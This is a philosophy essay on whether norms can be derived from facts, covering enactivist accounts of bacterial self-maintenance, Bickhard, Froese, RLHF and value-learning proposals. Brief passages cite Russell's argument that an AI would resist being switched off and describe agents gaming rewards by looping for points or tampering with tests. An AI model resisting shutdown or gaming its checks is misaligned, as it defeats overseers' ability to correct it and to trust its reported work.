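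One of the two main arguments against the shared assumption comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Ryle wrote that a migrating bird does nothing beyond flying south. When we call it migrating, we tell "a more pregnant story" about the same event, one that supports further predictions. Similarly, a camera can't separately record the skill in a skilful performance. Heras-Escribano and de Pinedo-García conclude that words for abilities don't name extra facts for biologists to discover. These words help us draw inferences and, where there is a right and a wrong way to do something, evaluate how an agent did it.

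This shows at most that "migrating" doesn't name an extra event. A bird that a storm blows south isn't migrating, and the difference seems to lie in further facts about its physiology and what its species does each autumn. An enactivist could likewise say that following a norm is a fact about how the bacterium's swimming relates to its metabolism, not an additional event.

The other argument is that the enactive account commits an is-ought fallacy. Regular behavior can't show that something is following a norm. A planet keeps to its orbit very reliably, but it can't make a mistake the way a chess player can in the Evans Gambit. Heras-Escribano and de Pinedo-García add that nobody can train a bacterium not to malfunction. They follow Wilfrid Sellars, who held that when we say someone knows something, we are placing her state among the things people can justify and give reasons for, rather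 than describing it.

This criticism is directed at Barandiaran and Egbert by name, but part of it doesn't apply to their model. The norm in their model doesn't depend on how cells usually behave, so a cell that always swam away from food would violate it every time. A planet has no comparable norm. Training also seems to be the wrong test, because nobody can train a kidney, yet doctors still say that kidneys fail. But the gap between facts and norms remains, because the normative field records how much more food a cell would need to survive, and someone who accepts every number in it can still deny that the cell ought to survive.

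Heras-Escribano and de Pinedo-García also deny that a single cell could have a norm of its own. They rely on Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who seems to have learned addition from small numbers. When his teacher asks him to add 2 to 1,000, he answers 1,004 and insists that the rule was to add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that. If his own interpretation determined what was correct, he could never be wrong. They conclude that norms require a community that trains its members and corrects their mistakes.

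Unlike the pupil, the simulated cell doesn't interpret its norm. Its sensor makes random errors, so it can run when the food level is actually falling, and what "seems right" to it can differ from what is right even without a community. Adding a community isn't enough to derive norms from facts, either. It is a fact about teachers that they mark 1,004 as wrong, just as it is a fact about a duelling society that it scorns people who refuse to fight.

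Heras-Escribano and de Pinedo-García avoid this problem by denying that normative statements describe facts. On their view, to say that someone added correctly is to evaluate what she did by a community's shared standards, so they don't need to derive norms from facts. Their view also changes the comparison with AI, since a symbolic program might have a better chance than a bacterium of joining a community that corrects its members. But they would require more than correction. They argue that a talking parrot has no linguistic ability because it can't be committed to the consequences of what it utters.

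### Agents that act

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman objects to Hume's law because he thinks Hume considered a mind that knows its world and overlooked an agent that acts in it. Solving for Pattern's *Stuart Kauffman on is/ought, knowing/acting* quotes the objection from a 2013 chapter. Kauffman and the philosopher Philip Clayton count something as an agent if it reproduces itself, has a boundary, can use energy to do work in a repeatable cycle, and can tell food from everything else and act on the difference. Bacteria qualify, whether or not they are conscious. Kauffman argues that once there is action, "doing 'it' well or poorly enters inevitably", and "ought" enters with it.

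The enactive account is partly right. We can't describe a bacterium as looking for food without implying that it succeeds if it finds some and fails if it doesn't. If statements about what agents are doing count as factual, then some facts include a standard of success, and describing the world only as a collection of neutral objects leaves those facts out.

But doing something well is different from having a reason to do it. A burglar can pick a lock well or badly, and his skill doesn't settle whether he ought to pick it. We can deduce from "the bacterium was looking for food" and "it found none" that it failed, but not that it should have been looking. If "looking" implies an ought, then that ought was already in the premises.

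Kauffman is also unfair to Hume, whose claim about motivation is entirely about what makes agents act. Kauffman's account does better as a causal explanation. He points out that evolution could favour an ability to tell food from poison only because living cells that benefited from it already existed. This may explain how organisms came to evaluate things, but it leaves open whether their evaluations are justified.

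Pragmatists in the tradition of Charles Peirce and John Dewey have a related complaint about Hume's view of experience. Hume asks the reader to examine a murder and find the vice in it, and says the vice "entirely escapes you" as long as you consider only the object. A pragmatist can reply that experience includes acting and wanting as well as looking. A wolf that finds fresh tracks in the snow takes them as a sign of a hare and a meal. It is a fact that eating would satisfy the wolf's hunger, and that is good for the wolf. Hunger and its relief are as much a part of nature as the tracks, so at least some values rest on facts.

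The wolf and the hare it is chasing evaluate the chase differently. If "good for" means "satisfies the needs of", the facts entail that a catch would be good for the wolf and an escape would be good for the hare, but not which of these ought to happen. The pragmatist account is hard to dispute as an account of causes, since hunger clearly does make wolves hunt.

The enactive account is most interesting as an account of justification. Someone's painful hunger seems an excellent reason for her to eat, and perhaps for other people to feed her, even if no ought statement follows from it logically. But much of this reason's force seems to come from how hunger feels, and a bacterium presumably feels nothing. If feeling is what makes hunger a reason, then self-maintenance alone doesn't create reasons, and enactivists place the origin of norms too early in the history of life.

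### Words that nobody can translate back

Mark Bickhard's reply to Hume concerns definitions. In *The Interactivist Model*, he reconstructs the usual argument for Hume's law as follows. Every term in the conclusion of a valid argument must either occur in the premises or be defined using terms that do. We can replace each defined term with its definition, such as "bachelor" with "unmarried man", until only terms from the premises are left. If those are all factual, the conclusion is factual too.

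Bickhard calls this replacement back-translation and objects that some definitions don't allow it. The mathematician David Hilbert defined the basic terms of geometry *implicitly*, through axioms relating them to one another. Bickhard (2015), in *The Metaphysics of Emergence*, gives the example "Two Xs determine a Y". This is true if the Xs are points and the Y is the line through them. It is also true if the Xs are lines and the Y is the point where they meet, provided we let parallel lines meet at infinity. The axiom limits what X and Y can be without supplying a phrase to replace them. Perhaps "ought" could enter an argument in the same way.

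The proof about the drowning child requires only an interpretation that makes the premises true and the conclusion false, so it doesn't rely on back-translation. An implicit definition of "ought" might start with the axiom that anyone who ought to pursue an end ought to take the necessary means. This axiom is still true if nobody ought to do anything, so adding it to the facts doesn't produce any duties. An axiom that did produce one, such as "an organism ought to do what keeps it alive", would be a bridge principle, and calling it part of a definition wouldn't give a sceptic a new reason to accept it.

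Hilbert's example also suggests a dilemma. Just as points and lines can change places, something other than "ought", such as "is required by the duelling code", might satisfy the axioms for "ought". If the axioms and the facts don't rule out such alternatives, they don't settle what anyone ought to do. If they do rule them out, a theorem by Evert Beth applies. In first-order logic, whenever axioms fix a term's extension given all the other terms, the term can be explicitly defined using those other terms, so back-translation is possible after all.

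Bickhard replies that Beth's theorem fails for some combinations of logics and models. He adds that where it holds, the implicit and explicit definitions need only apply to the same things and may still differ in other ways. Both points are correct, but neither removes the word "ought" from the axioms, which remain premises that someone can reject.

Bickhard calls his argument "brush clearing" because it doesn't derive a norm, but only removes an obstacle to the idea that norms *emerge*, meaning that they are genuinely new properties of certain ways of organising processes. He believes that Hume's argument, if sound, would rule out every kind of emergence, because a conclusion could only recombine what was already in the premises. But the obstacle probably never existed, because something can emerge without being entailed by a description of what came before. By Pigden's theorem about hedgehogs,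 a description of the early Earth that doesn't mention bacteria entails nothing substantive about bacteria, yet bacteria did appear.

Bickhard's own account of norms starts with a candle flame. The flame keeps itself hot enough to burn, draws in fresh oxygen and melts the wax that feeds it. Each of these activities serves a function, in Bickhard's sense, because it helps keep the flame going. The flame can do nothing else if the wax runs out, but a bacterium can switch between swimming and tumbling as conditions change, so it also maintains its ability to maintain itself. A part *has* a function if the rest of the system depends on it to serve that function. The rest of the body depends on the heart to pump the blood that carries oxygen, so a heart that doesn't pump is defective by that standard.

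This gives a clear sense in which facts could make something a norm, but the norm is relative to whichever system it helps to maintain. Bickhard says in a note that stability is not itself normative, and that functions are normative in relation to it. For example, a growing tumour makes new blood vessels form, and the vessels feed it. On Bickhard's definition, these facts entail that the vessels serve a function for the tumour, which may help to explain why it persists. A surgeon still has good reason to cut them off, because whether keeping them is justified depends on whether the tumour is worth maintaining.

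### An incomplete nature

Froese himself came to doubt that self-maintenance is enough. In *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics* (2019), he and Taguchi accept that things matter to an organism because its existence is precarious. But they think this makes sense only if the organism's existence is its own doing. They ask how we could justify saying so if the universe is deterministic, since the organism might then merely undergo its life.

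Froese and Taguchi use labels that look like programming operators for different ways of fitting the mind into nature. "Nature++" adds something to physical processes, such as mental representations. "Nature==", the view of many enactivists, identifies the mind with the activity of brain, body and surroundings. Froese and Taguchi propose "nature--", which takes something away. On their view, the objective facts about a living thing are incomplete and don't fully determine its behaviour, which leaves room for its point of view to make a difference.

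They suggest testing this with a version of quantum physics' two-slit experiment in which an organism has to pass through one of two identical slits in a wall. They expect that nobody could reliably predict its choice on each trial, no matter how simple or well understood the organism was. But a robot that chose a slit by counting clicks from a radioactive source would be just as unpredictable, so the predicted result wouldn't show that meaning had anything to do with the organism's choice.

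A referee made the similar objection that if nature is indeterministic, an organism's behaviour is undetermined because of what nature is like, not because the agent is free. Froese and Taguchi replied that freedom is part of nature and that they had discussed only a necessary condition for it. They considered the difference between freedom and general indeterminacy highly important but too big a problem for the paper. The referee also imagined an artificial agent that used quantum models to make decisions but still didn't grasp what its actions meant. Froese and Taguchi agreed that indeterminacy isn't sufficient for meaning, but still considered it necessary.

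Even that is doubtful. The referee described someone who can't avoid acting as she does but knows why she acts that way. Froese and Taguchi answer that she isn't really acting, and compare her to a swimmer pushed around by waves. But the waves push the swimmer whatever she thinks, whereas a person's reasons can make a difference even in a deterministic world. Someone who leaves a building because she smells smoke would have stayed if she hadn't smelled any. Many philosophers, including Hume, have thought this sort of dependence is all the freedom an agent needs.

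Froese has since developed the proposal with Karelin and Ikegami in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*. They require that behaviour directed at an end be measurably different, at least in principle, from behaviour that isn't, and that the difference not come from bodily processes that already have a complete explanation of their own. Suppose Sid climbs a hill because he wants to. They argue that if processes in his brain fully explain the climb, his purpose as such has no effect on it. They propose that purposes show up as extra unpredictability in the body, so that when meaning has more influence, measurements of the body's activity are harder to compress into a short description.

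Froese and colleagues call these suggestions speculative, and they accept that it is hard to separate one source of disorder in an organism from the others. Even with better measurements, unpredictability wouldn't distinguish better from worse, as a norm does. For example, a bacterium's purpose might make its swimming equally hard to predict whether it swam towards sugar or away from it.

The proposal is about how purposes could have effects, so it bears on derivation only in the causal sense. It also doesn't obviously favour organisms over symbolic programs, since an engineer can connect a program to a quantum random number generator. Froese could answer that this randomness wouldn't come from the program's own purposes, but then he would need some other reason to think that the program has no purposes.

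### Norms inside a simulation

Barandiaran and Egbert's cell exists only as a simulation on a digital computer, which stores numbers for the cell's chemicals and food and updates them by formal rules. This creates a dilemma for anyone who uses such models to support Froese's argument. If the simulated cell has norms of its own, then a formal system can produce norms without deriving them from facts. If it has none, the model only describes norms.

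Even if the cell has norms, they might not belong to the program. The program stores statements about the cell, such as the current amount of each chemical, but the cell itself stores no statements. A defender of Froese could say that the cell has norms and the program running it has none, much as the systems reply to Searle distinguishes the man from the room. Froese's claim would then be literally true, but it would rule out little, because an engineer could simulate a more complicated self-maintaining creature and let its norms direct the rest of the program.

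In *Life is precious because it is precarious*, Froese (2017) denies that computation is enough and argues that a meaningful perspective depends on the possibility of death. On his account, life matters to an individual because the individual has to keep itself going at every moment and cannot be replaced. A simulated cell is easy to replace, since an experimenter can save its state before it dies, restore it afterwards or run a thousand copies at once.

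Being irreplaceable seems an odd requirement, though. Laboratories routinely freeze bacteria and revive them years later, and a bacterium makes a near-perfect copy of itself when it divides. Sugar presumably matters to these bacteria if it matters to any. Froese has a better case if he relies on the physical process of self-maintenance, which the computer represents but doesn't carry out.

Models can still be useful if they only describe norms. Engineers use simulations to find out when a wing will stall, even though the simulations don't fly. Barandiaran and Egbert's model can similarly show which states would be precarious for a cell with a certain metabolism. It can't show that precariousness creates norms, because someone who thought that cells have no norms could run the model and get the same normative field.

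A physical machine could avoid the dilemma. *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics* cites work on EcoBot-III, a robot that gets its electricity from living microbes that digest its food. If the robot goes too long without feeding them, they die. Its frame and circuits would survive, so it is only partly precarious. But it would depend on food in the same way if a symbolic program controlled it.

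### From survival to morality

Even if enactivists are right that every organism has its own norms, those norms may have little to do with morality. A tapeworm that attaches firmly to its host's gut is doing well by its own norm. A woman who drowns while saving a stranger's child has done badly by the standard of her own survival, but most people would admire her. Froese and Taguchi acknowledge that "more has to be said" about norms that don't concern avoiding death. Self-sustaining habits might supply some of these norms, but such habits can include cruelty.

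In *Ethical Know-How*, a book of lectures from the early 1990s, the enactivist Francisco Varela argued that ethics is mostly a practical skill and only occasionally a matter of reasoning from principles. He drew on the ancient Chinese philosopher Mencius, who thought that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm before thinking of any advantage to themselves. On this view, a good person learns to extend this kind of response to other situations. Giovanna Colombetti and Steve Torrance later questioned whether responsibility for what happens between people always lies with individuals alone, because an encounter can develop in ways that none of the participants intended.

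This is a plausible account of how good people act, but it doesn't explain what makes them good. Con artists are also skilled at responding to people, and a feud can sustain itself for generations because each act of revenge provokes the next. To say which skills and interactions are good, enactive ethics needs a further principle, for example that people should respect other beings' efforts to maintain themselves. This principle is attractive, but it doesn't follow from the fact that each being is trying to maintain itself. Gewirth faced the same difficulty when he tried to derive what other people owe an agent from what every agent needs.

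Some people hope that an AI system with a humanlike way of life would come to have humanlike concerns. Cannon, in *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, applies this idea to the value alignment problem, which is how to make the values of AI systems match human ones. For example, a system with the goal of solving climate change might find that the simplest solution is to get rid of humans. Cannon thinks such a system fails because it doesn't find the same things relevant as people do. The argument runs roughly as follows:

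1. What an entity values depends on what is relevant to it.
2. What is relevant to it depends on what kind of being it is.
3. So what it values depends on what kind of being it is.
4. Similar kinds of beings will share values.
5. So if AI systems and humans are similar kinds of beings, they will share values.

Cannon therefore proposes making AI as similar to humans as possible. It would have a body, live in a physical and social environment, extend its abilities with tools, and have to keep itself alive.

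The fourth step is the weakest. Humans are all the same kind of being, yet they often disagree about values. Cannon concedes that similarity doesn't guarantee shared values, and mentions that people have built nuclear weapons that threaten their own species. The proposal is more plausible if it is limited to the claim that similar beings share a sense of what is relevant. But sharing that sense can make conflict more likely. For example, two starving people might fight over the last loaf of bread because it is relevant to both of them.

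Giving AI a need to survive could also add to the danger that Cannon wants to reduce. Cannon quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it usually couldn't achieve the goal once it was off. That reason may disappear after it has delivered the coffee. But a machine that had to maintain itself to exist, and cared about doing so, would still have a reason to resist.

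## Systems that learn from data

Froese blames symbolic AI in the slides, but a system that starts with only facts would seem to face Hume's gap however it stores them. Language models are a good test because they store what they have learned as billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can point to a line that contains a model's goal.

### From text to preferences

Engineers train a language model in stages. First, they have it predict each word in an enormous collection of text from the words before it (more precisely, each token, which may be only part of a word). Suppose a passage reads "The fern is dry, so you should water it", and the model has reached "should". It gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, and "water" gets 20%. The training program calculates a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 1.6. If "water" had got 80%, the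 penalty would have been only about 0.2. The program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the penalty.

Training already involves a standard of better and worse, which is how well the model predicts text. The model learns from a pamphlet in praise of duelling in the same way as from a sermon against it, because each is a record of what somebody wrote. For the purposes of training, even "you should water it" is a fact about which word came after "should", although one could say that the model's starting point isn't purely factual because the text is full of statements about what people should do.

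The engineers then train the model on what people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The engineers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. In the usual version, the scores predict people's choices like this:

```
probability that people prefer A to B  =  1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))
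```

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. Finally, the engineers adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

By itself, the reward model only predicts what people will choose, and a novelist could use it to find replies that readers would hate. It guides the language model only because the last step pushes the scores up. The reward model is therefore like McCarthy's "want" premise, and the last step is like his "do" rule. If an engineer reversed a sign and made this step push the scores down, the same choices would train the language model to give the answers people liked least.

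In a variant called Constitutional AI, developers write principles, for example that answers should be helpful and harmless. The model uses these principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and the developers train it on the revisions. The principles are again readable sentences, as they might be in a symbolic program, but they influence the model through training rather than as premises in a deduction.

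### Goals that nobody wrote down

Better deduction wouldn't enable AI systems to derive an ought from facts. They now produce computer-checked proofs of famous conjectures, but even a system this good at mathematics couldn't prove from the three lines about the drowning child that the robot ought to rescue the child, because no valid proof exists.

Training can still give a system a goal, including one its developers didn't want. Roff (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play a racing game called Coast Runners. The engineers rewarded it for scoring points, assuming that this was how to win. The agent learned to score points indefinitely by circling in one part of the course, so it never finished the race.

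Newer agents sometimes cheat on tasks. For example, a coding agent told to make a program pass a set of tests may tamper with the tests instead of fixing the program. Presumably no developer wrote down cheating as a goal. A likely cause is that training rewarded high scores, and cheating is sometimes the easiest way to get one. If so, facts about scores caused the agents to pursue a goal that nobody had stated, though hardly anyone would say those facts justified it.

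Goals like these make it harder to say that a machine's goals belong to its engineers. The engineers at OpenAI wanted the agent to win the race, so circling was not their goal. A defender of Froese can answer that it wasn't the agent's own goal either, because nothing was at stake for the agent, and points counted as success only because somebody had connected them to the training program. That may be right, but a defender could say the same of a symbolic program as of a neural network.

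### Learning morality from people

Boyles (2024) argues in *Can’t Bottom-up Artificial Moral Agents Make Moral Judgements?* that learning doesn't help. "Bottom-up" agents get no ethical principles from their programmers and must acquire morality by evolving or learning. Boyles reasons that they can do this only by collecting data, that data are facts, and that no evaluation follows from facts alone. Boyles concludes that their apparent moral judgements lack any proper grounding.

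In earlier work, Boyles made a similar argument about "top-down" agents, whose programmers supply the principles. Such an agent has a model of the world and a function that ranks outcomes, and Boyles thinks it can't combine the two without inferring an ought from facts. But Pearl's program does combine them, and it can derive an instrumental ought because it has the ranking from the start.

Boyles is more convincing about the decisions that data can't settle. Suppose a system is meant to learn ethics by combining the views of everyone in a society. The researcher Seth Baum has pointed out that somebody first has to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. That includes deciding whether to count children, psychopaths or even bacteria, which would vastly outnumber everyone else. The method of combining views can also change the result. If 60 people would slightly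 prefer a new road and 40 would lose their homes, a vote favours the road, but a method that accounts for how strongly people feel might not. The system could learn how people usually settle such questions, but that fact alone wouldn't establish how to settle them.

The argument about data has a problem, because children learn morality in much the same way. They notice what people do and what earns praise or blame. If learning a moral judgement from such facts made it groundless, most human moral judgements would be groundless too. How someone came to hold a view is a separate question from whether the view is justified. Boyles mentions that some designers want to educate machines as we educate children, but doesn't treat the comparison as an objection.

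Roff goes further and concludes that AI systems "will never be morally prescriptive", because they can't learn without empirical data, and even simulated data is built on real data. This premise is too strong, since in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play superb chess from games against itself, without any records of human games. But its programmers had supplied the rules, including what counts as winning, so the example doesn't show that learning can produce values from nothing.

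Roff also rejects a proposal by Kim and colleagues to anchor a machine's behaviour in ethical principles, arguing that training on empirical cases can't lead to a normative conclusion. This seems unfair, because the oughts in the proposal come from the principles, not the cases. Roff then says that if we want AI systems to act ethically, we have to train them to do so. Roff's two claims about training are compatible if training only has to cause ethical behaviour, while people justify the standards they train for.

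Expecting the data to justify those standards would be dangerous. Some authorities use machine learning to rank professors, assess high-school applications or predict whether prisoners will reoffend. EUIdeas' *AI, Hume and a guillotine* (2021) warns that a machine trained on a society's past will "ossify" its norms. For example, a model trained on a school's past admissions learns whom the school used to favour. If the school was unfair to applicants from poor districts, the model is likely to be unfair to them too, because the records don't mark the unfair decisions as mistakes.

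### Assuming a normative framework

Engineers can avoid some of these objections by supplying part of the norm themselves. They could assume that a household robot ought to do what its owner prefers, and use data only to find out what that is. In an *assistance game*, a design that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, the machine models a person as having a utility function, which is a numerical ranking of outcomes. The machine isn't given the ranking but learns about it from what the person does. If the owner keeps switching off a noisy pump in the evening, for example, the robot infers that she values quiet.

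Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, answers that this "relocates the is-ought gap rather than crossing it". On this view, engineers who represent a person's values as a utility function have already made a normative choice, even if they consider it technical.

Spizzirri is right that the assumption about utility functions only moves the gap between facts and norms. But every bridge principle does this, and it is consistent with Hume's law. The objection works against someone who claims to derive the whole norm from data, a claim the assumption was meant to avoid. It's also doubtful that this assumption is the normative one, since whether a person's preferences fit a single ranking is largely a question for psychology. The assumption that the robot ought to serve those preferences is more clearly normative.

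Spizzirri takes a better argument against utility functions from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality often have no common measure. Suppose a program that moderates a website can leave a post up, add a warning or delete it. It scores these options 8, 6 and 3 for free expression, and 3, 6 and 8 for safety. No option is better than another on both counts. The program can leave them unranked, but it still has to choose one, and if Berlin is right, no further fact would settle how to weigh expression against safety.

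Spizzirri also argues that records of people's choices can't determine what a system ought to value. Someone who chooses answer A over answer B may have a deep ethical commitment, or may be acting on a whim, following other people, misunderstanding the answers or trying to influence the model. The recorded choice is the same in every case, and Spizzirri thinks no amount of data about behaviour could resolve the ambiguity.

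This combines two different gaps. The first is between a person's choice and her reason for it. That gap is factual, and more data often helps to close it. Researchers can ask her why she chose one option over another, or show her the same pair next week to see whether her choice was a whim. The second is Hume's gap between what she values and what anyone *ought* to value, which asking her again won't close.

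Some philosophers believe that there are objective moral facts, which good enough data might reflect. Spizzirri replies that these philosophers disagree about what the facts are, and that we would have no way of knowing when a machine had found them. This is a serious practical difficulty, but no longer a logical barrier. Scientists also have to estimate facts that their data don't entail, although they usually have a clearer idea of what would count against a theory.

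*The Specification Trap* argues mainly against *closed* specifications of values, which developers fix and then train a system to satisfy. For example, developers might train a system to be transparent, defined as explaining its reasoning clearly. If the system later becomes able to give clear explanations that don't match how it reached its answers, these would satisfy the specification as well as accurate ones do. Spizzirri says retraining merely replaces "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot", and recommends systems that form and revise their values through continuing interaction with people.

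An open specification may suit a changing world better than a closed one, but Hume's is-ought gap is no reason to prefer it. Each interaction only gives the system more facts about what people say and do, and Spizzirri concedes that an open specification wouldn't solve the gap "in the philosophical sense".

### Learning norms from emotions

In *Designing ethical AI in the shadow of Hume's guillotine*, Saariluoma and Leikas (2020) distinguish between weak and strong ethical AI. A weak system applies values people have given it, while a strong one would generate new values from facts. They say strong ethical AI is impossible if Hume is right. Saariluoma, a cognitive scientist, has argued in two papers of his own that Hume was wrong.

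Saariluoma (2020) argues in *Hume's Guillotine Resolved* that Hume was wrong to treat reason and emotion as opposites, because they work together in the mind. A person who understands that a situation is dangerous feels afraid. She remembers what she did, what happened and how it felt, which Saariluoma together calls a primary ethical schema. When people discuss their schemas, some become shared norms or even laws.

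Saariluoma thinks a machine could take over part of this process by recording how people respond to various situations and learning which features go with unpleasant emotions. It could then look for actions that lead to such situations and propose rules against them, and so might discover a norm that nobody had given it.

Saariluoma (2021), in *Hume's guillotine and intelligent technologies*, uses the coronavirus pandemic as an example of how people derive goals from facts. Governments learned about the disease from experience around the world, especially in China, and soon closed schools, borders and restaurants. He concludes that facts formed the basis of values.

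Hume could have accepted most of this account, since he allowed that a passion can rest on a false belief. In any case, how beliefs and emotions interact is relevant to his claim about motivation but not to his is-ought claim.

The pandemic example also leaves out a judgement about how much different harms matter. Two ministers could agree about how many infections a school closure would prevent and how much learning children would lose, and still disagree about whether to close the schools. A machine could add data about how parents, pupils and patients feel, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh those feelings against one another.

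In the society with the duelling code, a man who refuses a challenge feels terrible shame, and so does his family. A machine that learned from these emotions might well propose that men should accept challenges. What it learned could be a good explanation of how the code arose, but it wouldn't show that the code is binding on anyone.

Saariluoma accepts that people would have to discuss a machine's proposals and decide whether they are valid. This is a sensible safeguard, but it leaves the people in the discussion to work out why a norm is binding. Saariluoma and Leikas were more cautious about machines in *Ethics in designing intelligent systems* (2020). They agreed that Hume's separation of facts and norms was ill-founded, but held that machines "cannot initiate ethical rules themselves".

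The proposal is stronger if the facts only have to justify a norm without entailing it. The fact that something causes agony is an excellent reason not to do it, and a system's data about millions of people might include more about what causes agony than any one of those people knows. But the data wouldn't make the system avoid causing agony, since a torturer could use the same data to choose his methods.

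### Competence without a living body

Saariluoma's machine would have data about feelings without necessarily having feelings. Enactivists long expected that a system without a living being's point of view would be unable to use language competently. Froese (2026), in *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, acknowledges that language models have overturned this expectation. In his view, enactivists must accept either that language models can make sense of things without living bodies or that competence with language doesn't require making sense of things.

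Froese responds to Adam Frank, Evan Thompson and Marcelo Gleiser, who argued in 2024 that no AI system comes close to grasping what is relevant. He thinks their position was persuasive largely because earlier AI had failed, and that language models have now overcome the problem of commonsense knowledge in practice. He also thinks that separating competence from sense-making would undermine their view that human cognition is closely tied to lived experience. He therefore accepts that language models are a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker, with a form of embodiment that depends on technology.

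This is a change from 2017, when Froese denied that computation was enough for a meaningful perspective, which he thought depended on the possibility of death.

Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, gives a reason to prefer the other side of the dilemma. Durt distinguishes the context in which people use language from the surrounding words, or "co-text". A model transforms co-text, and doesn't by itself place the words in the wider context of human life. In Durt's view, it can make up for this remarkably well because people were making sense of their world when they wrote the text, which shaped the patterns in it.

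Birhane and McGann (2024) also draw on the enactive approach and reject the assumptions that a language is a complete thing and that data can capture all of it. Their argument may help explain what language models lack, but it doesn't explain why they do so well.

Froese's objection to separating competence from sense-making isn't decisive either. A calculator can add without understanding numbers, but this doesn't show that understanding plays no part when a person adds. Likewise, human language could depend on lived experience even if a machine can produce similar results another way.

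Both sides of the dilemma cause problems for Froese's original argument. If language models are sense-makers, then a digital computer can make sense of things by updating numbers according to formal rules. A patient person could do the same calculations on paper, much as Searle imagined doing with Chinese characters. Froese would then need to explain why a system that follows formal rules can make sense of things if it stores unreadable numbers, but not if it stores readable statements. He could point out that systems of hand-written statements never became this competent, which is good evidence against building AI that way but doesn't show that the method fails in principle.

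If language models are competent without making sense of anything, a system to which nothing matters can pick out what is relevant in a huge range of situations, though it makes mistakes. Froese treated symbolic AI's difficulty with this as a symptom of its failure to settle what ought to be done. But if a machine can largely overcome the difficulty without norms of its own, a lack of norms probably didn't cause it.
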